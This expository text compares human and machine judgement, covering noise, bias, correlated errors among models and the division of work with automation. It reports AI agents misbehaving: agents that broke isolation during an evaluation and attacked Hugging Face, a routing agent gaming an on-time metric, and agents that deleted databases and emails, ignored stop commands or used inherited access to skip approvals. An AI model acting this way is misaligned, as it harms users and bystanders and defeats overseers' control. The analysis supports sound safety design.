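One condition for reliable intuition is that the signs a person could notice have a stable relationship with what happens next, which Kahneman and Klein call *high validity*. The other is that the person has had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and nursing often meet both conditions. Long-range political forecasting fails the first, and when the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' forecasts over many years, he found that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

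A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the best bets reliably improve the odds, so players can build skill. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that certain patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his predictions come true.

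The conditions apply to tasks more than to professions. A 1992 review by James Shanteau found expertise in livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, among others, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein think this mix is normal. A shuttle operator who estimates how long a van will block a street finds out within the hour whether the estimate was right, and makes another the next day, but has had no such practice in predicting whether a new route will attract passengers next year.

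How sure someone feels is a poor substitute for checking these conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he knew each one well enough to predict how they would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, yet he remained just as confident about each new candidate. Confidence tends to depend on how consistent the information is, so a few weak facts that repeat one another can make someone very sure.

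When people lack skill, an answer may still come to mind, and irrelevant things can shift it. In one type of experiment, researchers ask one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another group whether it costs more or less than $30,000. Both groups then estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein expect the two groups' estimates to differ by as much as $35,000, which is half the gap between the two figures. People in such experiments confidently deny that the first question affected them.

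### What the comparisons found

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical models. The predicted outcomes included success at college, violence and return to crime. The models used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study. Meehl thought this was partly because the clinicians neglected base rates, meaning how common an outcome is.

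*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 later studies of human health and behaviour. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate. According to Kahneman and Klein, the mechanical method did better in 63 of the studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. The studies in which the mechanical method did much better included predictions of academic performance, throat infections and job turnover.

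Grove and Meehl concluded from the same number of studies that the mechanical method is "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. Clinicians did no better than the formulas in 94% of the studies, which supports that wording, but in nearly half of the studies the two methods did about equally well. Grove and colleagues found a substantial advantage for the formulas in only 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. When the two methods do equally well, the formula can still be the better choice because running it costs less than paying a panel of clinicians.

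Kahneman and Klein reject the conclusion that experts are simply inept. Most of these tasks were noisy or complex, with only weak signs to go on, and the formulas were often wrong too. No study found clinicians missing a strong, plain sign that a formula used. People usually learn to spot such signs with enough practice and feedback. Formulas do better with weak signs because statistical analysis can detect them and a formula applies them every time.

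They also expect machines to do better than people at the other extreme, where the task is so predictable that people err only when their attention lapses. Their example is automatic airport trains.

Lending is their example of a task with weak signs, because few borrowers default. They say algorithms have made loan decisions fairer, faster and cheaper. Speed and cost are easy to check, but fairness and accuracy are harder, because a bank can't see whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

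### Bail decisions and the missing outcomes

Economists have studied this problem most closely in the courts, where judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared those decisions with a learned model's predictions. In one simulation, following the model cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

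A simulation of this kind has to deal with the *selective-labels problem*. Researchers can see whether a released defendant committed a crime, but not what a jailed defendant would have done. More generally, the data come from the same decision system that the researchers want to improve (D'Amour 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

When the model would release someone whom the judge jailed, released defendants with similar files may be a poor guide to how that person would have behaved. The judge may have jailed the defendant because of something the file doesn't show, such as a threat made in the courtroom. In that case, assuming that the defendant would have behaved like those who were released makes the model look better than it is.

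Kleinberg and colleagues used several methods to get around this problem. One relies on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. In an invented example, lenient judges release 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of those released commit a crime. Strict judges release 800 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 72 of those released commit a crime.

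Researchers can use the model to pick the 100 riskiest of the 900 people whom the lenient judges released. They already know how all 900 behaved. If 30 of those 100 committed a crime, jailing all 100 would leave 800 people released and 60 crimes. The 800 people whom the strict judges released committed 72 crimes, so using the model to choose whom else to jail would result in 12 fewer crimes than under the strict judges, or 17% fewer.

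This comparison tests only which other defendants a court should jail, beyond those the lenient judges already jailed. If even the lenient judges jailed a certain kind of defendant, their records can't show how such a person would behave after release.

Another objection is that judges may have aims other than preventing crime in general, such as preventing violence or reducing racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues checked both, and report that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection for those two aims, but not for a judge who releases a moderately risky defendant because there is nobody else to look after the children. Judged only by its effect on crime, that release may count as a mistake, even though the judge predicted the risk correctly and accepted it.

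In a later study of 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' risk, Courthouse News reports. The figure is a share of judges, not a measure of how much more accurate algorithms are, as the article explains it. Rambachan also cautions that replacing judges would not necessarily be better, because that depends on what the justice system is for.

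The judges are not a neutral standard on race either. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, also set in New York City, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates to disparate impact, meaning that the decisions treated defendants of equal risk differently by race. A model can have the same fault even if its developers leave race out, because other inputs, such as an address, can stand in for it.

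### Language models against professionals

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a trial on real bail cases. The trial randomly varied whether the judge saw a risk score's recommendation, and the judge always made the final decision. The analysis compared the judge alone, the judge with the score, and algorithms alone. Whether a decision counted as correct depended on what the defendant would do without cash bail, which is money the defendant must put up to be released.

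The method can also score systems that weren't part of the original trial, and it was used to score a large language model. Both the risk score and the language model classified defendants less accurately than the judge. Showing the judge the risk score didn't improve the judge's accuracy.

This result is compatible with the findings of Kleinberg and colleagues, who built their model from a large body of bail records and measured crime at a fixed rate of jailing. A ready-made risk score or a general language model may not fit the local cases as well. Language models have also improved a great deal since 2024, so the result is a poor guide to how a current one would perform. But it shows why a court shouldn't assume that a generally capable model will do well on the court's own cases.

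The same caution applies to claims that a language model diagnoses better than physicians. A hospital should ask whether the cases were vignettes or real patients, who gathered the facts, and how the researchers established the right diagnosis. A test on real patients, using notes taken before anyone knew the diagnosis, is much closer to conditions on a ward.

### Bias and noise

Kahneman and Klein's strongest evidence that inconsistency harms judgement is an experiment by Lewis Goldberg, published in 1970. In a study of 861 patients, he had 29 clinicians classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from the 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that weighted the scales to reproduce that clinician's answers as closely as possible. He then compared each clinician with their formula on new cases.

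The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no information that the clinicians lacked, but they applied each clinician's own weights consistently, while the clinicians gave varying answers to similar cases.

A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Let *e* be the error of one judgement of a case, and let *b* be the average error over many judgements of it. This average is the *bias*. Each error is then *b* plus a remainder, *e* − *b*, and squaring the sum gives

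*e*² = *b*² + 2*b*(*e* − *b*) + (*e* − *b*)²

Now average over all the judgements. The remainders average zero, so the middle term disappears. The average of the last term is the square of the *noise*, if noise means the standard deviation of the judgements. That leaves

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose operators in the invented shuttle fleet estimate how many minutes a broken-down van will block a street. Their estimates are right on average but vary, with a noise of 8 minutes. A rule always gives the same estimate for the same van, and that estimate is 5 minutes too long.

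| Source of the estimate | Bias (min) | Noise (min) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 0 | 8 | 64 |
| The rule | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Average of four independent operators | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Average of four copies of the rule | 5 | 0 | 25 |

The rule beats one operator, even though the operator has no bias. Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the squared noise by *n*, so the average of three operators beats the rule, with a score of 64 / 3, or about 21. Averaging copies of the rule doesn't help, because they all make the same error. Different models may share errors too.

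The four operators lose much of their advantage if their errors tend to be in the same direction, for instance because they all trust the same optimistic message from the towing company. If the correlation between any two operators' errors is *r*, the score of their average is 64 × (¼ + ¾*r*). The rule, with its score of 25, is better when *r* is above about 0.19. Operators should therefore write down their estimates before they talk to each other.

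Real rules err by different amounts on different cases, so developers can't correct them by subtracting a constant, as they could if a rule were 5 minutes too long for every van. If a rule is 5 minutes too long for half of the vans and 5 minutes too short for the rest, its average error is zero but its mean squared error is 25. To improve it, the developers have to find out what distinguishes the two groups.

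Squared error suits estimates where one big miss is worse than several small ones, because it counts a 10-minute miss as four times as bad as a 5-minute one. For a yes-or-no decision, an organisation would instead count the mistakes of each kind and decide how bad each kind is.

### Running a noise audit

An organisation can measure its noise without knowing the right answers, because noise is disagreement about the same case. It picks a sample of ordinary past cases, removes anything that reveals the outcome and gives every case to several people who normally do the work. They use the same form, work separately and don't discuss the cases until everyone has finished.

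This is what a very small audit of the shuttle operators might look like, with invented estimates in minutes:

| Case | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C | Operator D | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery van | 11 | 17 | 23 | 29 | 60 |
| Minor collision | 31 | 37 | 40 | 52 | 78 |
| Fallen branch | 24 | 36 | 24 | 36 | 48 |

The organiser calculates the variance for each case by squaring each estimate's distance from the case average, adding the squares and dividing by one less than the number of operators. The average of the three variances is 62, and its square root, 7.9 minutes, is the noise. A real audit uses the same arithmetic but needs far more than three cases.

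The audit can also show where the noise comes from. Over the three cases, operator A averages 22 minutes and operator D averages 39. In a standard analysis of variance, such steady differences between operators account for 42 of the 62. Showing the operators their own averages next to the real clearance times would probably reduce these differences considerably. The other 20 comes from operators who disagree about particular cases or are inconsistent from day to day.

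To separate those two, the organiser presents some of the cases again a few weeks later, slightly disguised. Half of the average squared difference between a person's two answers is the variance due to inconsistency. If operators' second answers typically differ from their first by 4 minutes, inconsistency accounts for 16 / 2 = 8 of the remaining 20.

The same audit works on a language model. The organiser should run every case several times, then again with the facts reordered or reworded, because differences in the answers caused by order or wording are also noise.

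### What the person knows and the model doesn't

Suppose the rule predicts from the type of vehicle, the street and the time of day that a van will be gone in 25 minutes. The operator then sees on the camera that the driver has shut the rear doors and climbed into the cab. It would be foolish for the operator to wait 25 minutes, because the van is probably about to leave. The rule doesn't take the driver's actions into account because its developers never included them as an input.

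Extra information doesn't always help, though. Meehl's clinicians had more of it than the formulas used, but their predictions were still less accurate. Kahneman's interviews with officer candidates made him confident in predictions that turned out to be inaccurate. Organisations should therefore test whether people improve on the model when they overrule it.

The test is easy when the outcome can be seen whatever anyone decides, as with the van. Operators record their own estimate and the reason for any departure from the rule before the street clears. Suppose they depart from the rule in 40 of 200 cases, and in those 40 the rule has a mean squared error of 100 and the operators' estimates have one of 60. Using the operators' estimates in those cases lowers the mean squared error over all 200 by 40 × (100 − 60) / 200 = 8. The comparison should include every departure, because people remember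 the ones that worked.

The recorded reasons can help show which departures from the rule are useful. Departing because "the driver is in the cab" may help a great deal, while departing because "this one feels slow" may do harm. If so, the developers can add the driver's presence to the rule's inputs, so that the operator still supplies the fact but the rule weighs it the same way every time.

The test is harder when the decision itself prevents anyone from learning whether it was right, as when a judge jails someone against a model's advice. Researchers can again compare judges who see similar cases but differ in how often they depart from the model. Where a mistake would do little harm, an organisation can also choose at random which departures take effect, and compare the results. In the shuttle fleet, that could work for choosing between two detours, but not for deciding whether to stop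 for someone lying near the road.

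## How people and machines fail

Dividing work between a person and a machine requires knowing how each goes wrong, as well as how often. A *failure mode* is a distinct way of going wrong, and different failure modes need different remedies. A bigger label may stop a shuttle operator from pressing the wrong button, but it won't help an operator who has misunderstood what is happening in the street. Before adding a second checker, a designer also has to know whether it would catch the first one's errors or repeat them.

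### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists usually sort human errors by whether the plan or its execution failed, a scheme that Donald Norman began and James Reason extended. In a *slip*, the person intends the right thing but does something else, as when an operator means to stop shuttle 14 and presses the button for shuttle 15. In a *lapse*, the person forgets a step, as when the operator holds a shuttle to let an ambulance through and never releases it. In a *mistake*, the person does what they intended, but the plan was wrong. For example, the operator thinks a waiting van is parked and approves a route around it just as the van pulls out.

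People often notice a slip right away because the result isn't what they intended, as when the wrong shuttle stops. A mistake is harder to notice because everything goes as the person planned, and a colleague with a fresh view is more likely to spot it. Experience protects against mistakes more than against slips, since skilled people pay little attention to routine actions. Designers can prevent many slips by keeping similar controls apart, and many lapses with reminders. To prevent mistakes, they usually have to give the operator better information.

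Fatigue slows reactions and makes lapses more common. Stress tends to narrow attention to whatever seems most urgent, so people miss signs elsewhere and hold on to their first explanation. People in a hurry skip checks. All three can happen at once, as when a shuttle catches fire near the end of a night shift. Automation adds other errors, because people may follow its wrong advice, stop paying attention while it runs well, or lose track of which mode it is in.

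### Putting a number on human error

Engineers who calculate the risk of a nuclear accident want a failure probability for each human action, as they have for each pump and valve. *Human reliability analysis* provides this as a *human error probability*, the chance that someone performing a given task gets it wrong.

Barbara Jean Bell, a risk analyst at Battelle's Columbus Laboratories, wrote a guide for the US nuclear industry that sets out the steps for estimating how likely human error is to make a task fail. The analyst visits the plant, talks or walks through the task, and breaks it into small actions. The analyst puts these into an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever an action can succeed or fail, then gives each action a nominal error probability, often from published tables, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. Finally, the analyst considers whether one error makes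 the next more likely and calculates the chance that the whole task fails.

SPAR-H, a simplified method that the US nuclear regulator published in 2005, shows how the adjustment works. It starts from an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies that probability by 10 if there is barely enough time, by 2 if stress is high and by 5 if fatigue, for example, has made the person less fit for the task. A rested operator who has to diagnose a fault under high stress in barely enough time therefore has an error probability of 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2.

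For a tired operator, the same multiplication gives 1, which would mean certain failure. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H corrects for this with

*p* × *m* / (*p* × (*m* − 1) + 1)

where *p* is the starting probability and *m* is the product of the multipliers. With *p* = 0.01 and *m* = 100, the result is about 0.5.

The multipliers are so round that they look like estimates, and much of the field relies on expert judgement because serious errors are too rare to count. Two analysts can reach different answers for the same task. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, developed a newer method partly to reduce this variation, but a panel of experts still estimated its probabilities. A related NRC method makes the analyst's reasoning easier to follow by dividing each action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams.

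Such figures are most useful for comparing two designs or finding the weakest step in a procedure. A shuttle company shouldn't treat an error rate from the nuclear industry as a measurement of its own staff, and it can count common errors itself. If its operators carry out 1,000 actions a day, a rate of 0.001 predicts about 30 errors a month, which the company can check against a month's log.

### How machines fail

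Some machine failures are *random hardware faults*. A camera cable corrodes or a motor bearing wears out, and nobody can predict exactly when. Duplicate parts work well against such faults because two cables are unlikely to fail in the same minute. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this success doesn't automatically carry over to software.

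Software fails because of *design faults*, not wear. These faults are present from the first day and cause a failure whenever the conditions that trigger them occur. If the shuttles' software mishandles 29 February, all 40 shuttles fail that morning, and restarting them doesn't help. Testing can't rule out rare design faults. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that statistical methods cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Designers of the most critical aircraft systems aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and a single computer would take about 114,000 years to run that long.

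*Bad sensor data* can make a working controller do the wrong thing. A dead sensor is fairly easy to detect, but one that sticks at a believable value is more dangerous. If a shuttle's speed sensor sticks at 3 metres per second, a controller set to hold 5 will keep opening the throttle. A second sensor of the same type helps unless ice has blocked both, so engineers often compare the reading with a different kind of measurement, such as satellite positioning.

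A learned model can also receive *inputs unlike its training data*. It still gives an answer, sometimes with high confidence. A pedestrian detector trained on ordinary street scenes may miss someone in a carnival costume, even though its code has no bugs. Testing it on more pictures of ordinary streets won't reveal the problem.

Finally, a machine can *meet its stated objective without doing what people intended*. If the shuttle company rewards its routing agent for the share of trips that arrive on time, the agent can raise that share by cancelling every trip that is running late.

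METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another made contact during a cybersecurity evaluation, and that 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Defense One (2026), METR's investigators found that the agents "seemed primarily motivated" to learn how to get the highest possible score.

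### Why a second copy is a poor check

People tend to err separately, as when one operator is tired today and another misreads a label tomorrow. But copies of the same machine err together, because any input or condition that causes an error in one copy causes it in the rest. Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* for several parts or copies failing at once from a shared cause.

Suppose a checker misses 5% of hazards. What matters about a second checker is how often it misses the hazards that the first one missed:

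joint misses = (first checker's miss rate) × (share of those that the second also misses)

Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of hazards. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. If the second is a copy that shares 80% of the first one's misses, both miss about 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, or 4%. Out of 10,000 hazards, the independent pair misses 25 and the two copies about 400. Adding more copies of the same machine helps very little, since most of those 400 hazards will get past them too.

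Adding a mediocre checker that fails for different reasons can therefore help more than adding a copy of an excellent one. If the second checker is independent and misses 20% of hazards, the pair together misses 1%, a quarter of what the two copies miss.

People aren't fully independent either. Two operators may have learned the same wrong rule from the same trainer, or may work the same long shift under the same pressure to keep the shuttles moving. A junior who sees a senior colleague's signature may hardly look at the case. THERP, a widely used US handbook of human error probabilities, gives formulas for this dependence. If *p* is the second person's usual miss rate, the chance that they miss what the first person missed is (1 + 6*p*)/7 for moderate dependence and (1 + *p*)/2 for high dependence.

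| Second checker, who alone misses 5% | Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent person | 5% | 0.25% |
| Person, moderate dependence | 19% | 0.93% |
| Person, high dependence | 52.5% | 2.6% |
| Copy that shares 80% of misses | 80% | 4% |

The THERP formulas are conventions, and someone has to judge which one applies, but they stop an analyst from multiplying small numbers until the risk seems to vanish. US nuclear guidance also suggests that the combined probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence should normally stay above about 1 in 100,000, because below that level it is hard to rule out odd events such as an operator's heart attack.

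### Programs written separately

The best-known test of whether people working separately make different errors used programmers. In the 1980s, engineers were already running two separately written programs side by side in the flap controls of the Airbus A310. Some people hoped that a vote among several programs could make up for the faults in each.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether an object was a threat that called for an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. Once each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random cases.

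Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected from independent failures, judging by the paper's test statistic. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. The students' university made little difference, as programs from the two universities often failed on the same cases.

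Some of the shared faults were ordinary gaps in reasoning. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these. This fault caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first program failed every time the second did, though if their failures had been independent, the two would probably not have failed together even once in the million cases.

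Knight and Leveson studied programs that students had written separately and found that about half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. This qualifies the contrast between people and machines, because people can make the same errors even when they work separately.

The experiment covered one short program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of voting criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The two researchers concluded that voting might still help, but by less than the theory of independent failures predicts.

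*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In the million-case test, two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, against about 115 expected. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents wrongly used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

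Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two sound programs can outvote it. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a group of three failed 419 times. Voting protects well against one bad program but poorly against an error that most of the voters share.

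Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a much wider range of tasks, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of that improvement. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

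### Language models that share their errors

Buying a second language model from a different company may not give an organisation an independent second opinion, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

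Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may therefore be worse at catching each other's errors, although they make fewer. If two models each miss 1% of hazards and share 90% of those misses, 0.9% of hazards get past both, which is still far better than the 4% in the earlier example.

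In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Multiple-choice questions may somewhat exaggerate how often models share errors, since a tempting wrong option attracts both models and people. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weak models' votes explain part of this gap, and a buyer may not know beforehand which model is best. Still, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, and the vote often missed it.

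Numerical estimates give a more general measure. Correlated errors weaken an average, as with the shuttle operators' estimates earlier. If the errors of *n* judges are equally large and any two have a correlation of *r*, the judges are worth this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models made rough numerical estimates, the correlation was 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models. Errors in the answer key could make models look wrong together, but removing the suspect questions changed little.

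*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three larger models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions. The models' average correlation was 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The table uses 0.2 for people.

| Judges | Correlation | Worth of 3 judges | Worth of 30 judges |
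|---|---|---|---|
| One small model, asked repeatedly | 0.906 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Different small models | 0.591 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Larger models, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Human forecasters | 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.4 |

Asking one small model the same question 30 times gives barely more independent information than asking it once. Thirty people give only about as much as four independent people would, but even three people give more than 30 answers from the model. These figures don't measure accuracy, and a single good model may beat the average of 30 people. An organisation can measure how correlated its proposed checkers' errors are by running a noise audit on cases with known answers.

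### What goes wrong with AI agents

Error rates and correlations describe an agent's answers but not its actions. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied documented failures between agents and people. They searched two public collections with 3,754 records of AI incidents and checked 950 candidates against the original news reports. They kept 695 in which a deployed agent had failed in its dealings with someone who used or encountered it. Their broad definition of an agent includes chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot.

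Two of the researchers described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped similar descriptions. The team then refined the groups into 12 failure modes over more than sixteen rounds. They classified an incident as low-autonomy if the person took part in each step, and high-autonomy if the agent led and the person only delegated, approved or watched. Two researchers separately classified 139 incidents and agreed closely on autonomy and fairly closely on the failure modes.

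In the table, one incident can count towards several failure modes. Of the 695, 453 were low-autonomy and 242 high-autonomy.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During use | Unclear agent role | People don't know that it is an AI, or in what role it acts | 63 | 25 |
| During use | Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
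| During use | Limited visibility | People can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| During use | Insufficient control | People can't easily pause or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| During use | Boundary violation | It does more than the person asked | 170 | 91 |
| After an error | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices before the error spreads | 114 | 38 |
| After an error | No timely intervention | People see the failure too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
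| After an error | Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop it or take over doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
| After an error | No effective repair | People can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | It moves away from its role or the person's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority | Old permissions carry over to new activities | 16 | 28 |
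| Over time | Unhealthy dependency | People rely on it for support or judgement they once had elsewhere | 49 | 5 |

All 12 failure modes occur at both low and high autonomy, but in different forms. At low autonomy, the result is often a false statement that someone still has to believe or act on, while at high autonomy the agent may already have acted. For example, when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31.

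People also have less time to react. A coding agent deleted a company's production database and backups in roughly nine seconds. In another incident, a user saw an agent deleting her emails and repeatedly told it to stop. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

Mistakes also become harder to repair, and they can harm people who never used the agent. One agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place.

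Even a rule that requires two people can fail. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights while fixing a bug. Those rights let it change a live system without a check by the engineer or by the second person who normally had to approve such changes. An AWS service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of a failure depends less on the model than on how much the agent does between moments of human involvement. This is plausible, but their data can't separate the two effects. They compared different products, and most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so the agents involved were also newer and more capable. They propose a better test that keeps the model and task the same and changes only how people are involved.

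The counts can't be read as failure rates either, since nobody knows how many times people used these agents without trouble. The search also seems to have missed more than 200 incidents, because 23 of a sample of 280 records it had passed over belonged in the study. All 23 fit the existing failure modes, so the list of modes is more reliable than the counts.

The shuttle company can use the list to compare two ways of running its routing agent. If the agent proposes a street closure and waits for approval, an operator can reject a bad proposal before any shuttle changes route. If it closes streets by itself and reports once an hour, all 40 shuttles could follow a bad route for most of an hour before anyone finds out.

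## Dividing the work between people and automation

*Function allocation* means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. The shuttle company has two ways of running its routing agent, which use the same software and differ only in who decides to close a street.

### The procedure

A designer starts by listing what the system has to do, without saying who will do it. Kaliardos and Hansman call this function analysis in *Semi-Structured Decision Processes* (1999). For example, "get the shuttle past a broken-down van" is a function, but "the operator steers around the van" also assigns the work to a person. The designer can split large functions into smaller ones, such as choosing a path and following it, and these can go to different parties.

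Before assigning each function to a person or a machine, the designer writes down how much time is available, how serious an error would be and whether anyone could undo it. Law or physical limits settle some assignments. For the rest, Kaliardos and Hansman describe three methods: give each function to whoever does it better, automate everything possible and leave people the remainder, or maximise some measure of value such as profit. They report that none of these has worked well in practice. Designers can rarely define "best" for a whole system in advance, they have no good model of how the operator thinks, and the best choice for each part may be bad for the whole system.

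The designer has to use judgement, based partly on how quickly an error would do damage, how serious it would be and whether it could be undone. If an error would do damage before a person could respond, the designer has to automate the function or slow the process down. If an error would be minor and easy to undo, automation can act and report afterwards. If an error would be serious and permanent but waiting is safe, a person should approve the action first. When an error would be immediate, serious and permanent, as in emergency braking, people can only choose the automation's settings and test it.

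Next, the designer checks the tasks left for the person. Together, they may be more work than anyone can do, or they may leave the person watching for hours with nothing to do. If so, the designer revises the assignments and checks again.

Engineers can do some of this checking before they build anything. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) use a computer simulation of a driver's thinking to produce a simplified model of what the driver might do. A program then searches for a control strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the simplified driver does. Any guarantee therefore covers only drivers who behave like the model. If the program finds no such strategy, the engineers refine the driver model or change what the automation can do. The researchers have demonstrated this on a simplified driving scenario but have not yet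 run the full cycle of refinement.

### The 1951 list

The rule of giving each function to a person or a machine, whichever does it better, goes back to a report on air traffic control for the US National Research Council, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. The report lists six abilities in which people seemed to surpass the machines of the day and five in which machines seemed to surpass people. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the original list. Later versions, some of them also under Fitts's name, have different entries.

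| Better in 1951 | Ability | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting faint light or sound | Instruments are ahead |
| People | Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Machines are ahead on many familiar patterns, such as faces, and weaker on unusual ones |
| People | Improvising and using flexible procedures | Agents can change their plans, but not dependably |
| People | Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Machines are ahead on storage; language models recall widely but sometimes invent facts |
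| People | Reasoning inductively, from cases to a rule | Machines are often ahead where many similar cases exist |
| People | Exercising judgement | Machines are ahead on some predictions; people still choose the aims |
| Machines | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Still ahead, but a language-model agent can be slower than a person |
| Machines | Repetitive, routine tasks | Fixed-rule machines are still ahead; agents vary from run to run |
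| Machines | Storing information briefly and erasing it completely | Still true of ordinary memory, but developers can't easily remove one fact from a trained model |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including calculation | Still ahead, most dependably with ordinary software |
| Machines | Doing many things at once | Still ahead |

The entry on inductive reasoning has changed the most. In 1951, Fitts and his colleagues wrote that nobody had built a machine that could do it. Machine learning now does it routinely, and the formulas that matched or beat clinicians are a simple form of it. De Winter and Dodou already counted face recognition, lip-reading and chess among the tasks in which computers could surpass people under some conditions.

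However, most of the machines that have caught up with people lack the traditional advantages of machines. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, compares older automation, whose output is predictable, with AI systems, which can learn and to some degree reason but whose output is uncertain and depends on context. A designer who reads that "machines are better at routine tasks" therefore has to check which kind of machine the claim refers to.

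Xu also lists weaknesses of AI, including poor performance on data unlike the training data, invented facts and no understanding of causes. Much of that list comes from work published between 2019 and 2023. The claim about causes now looks too broad, since agents can run a program, work out why it failed and repair it. Xu's warning about unfamiliar inputs is more reliable, and it applies to a shuttle that may encounter an unusual event such as a carnival.

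### Capability at the reliability a task needs

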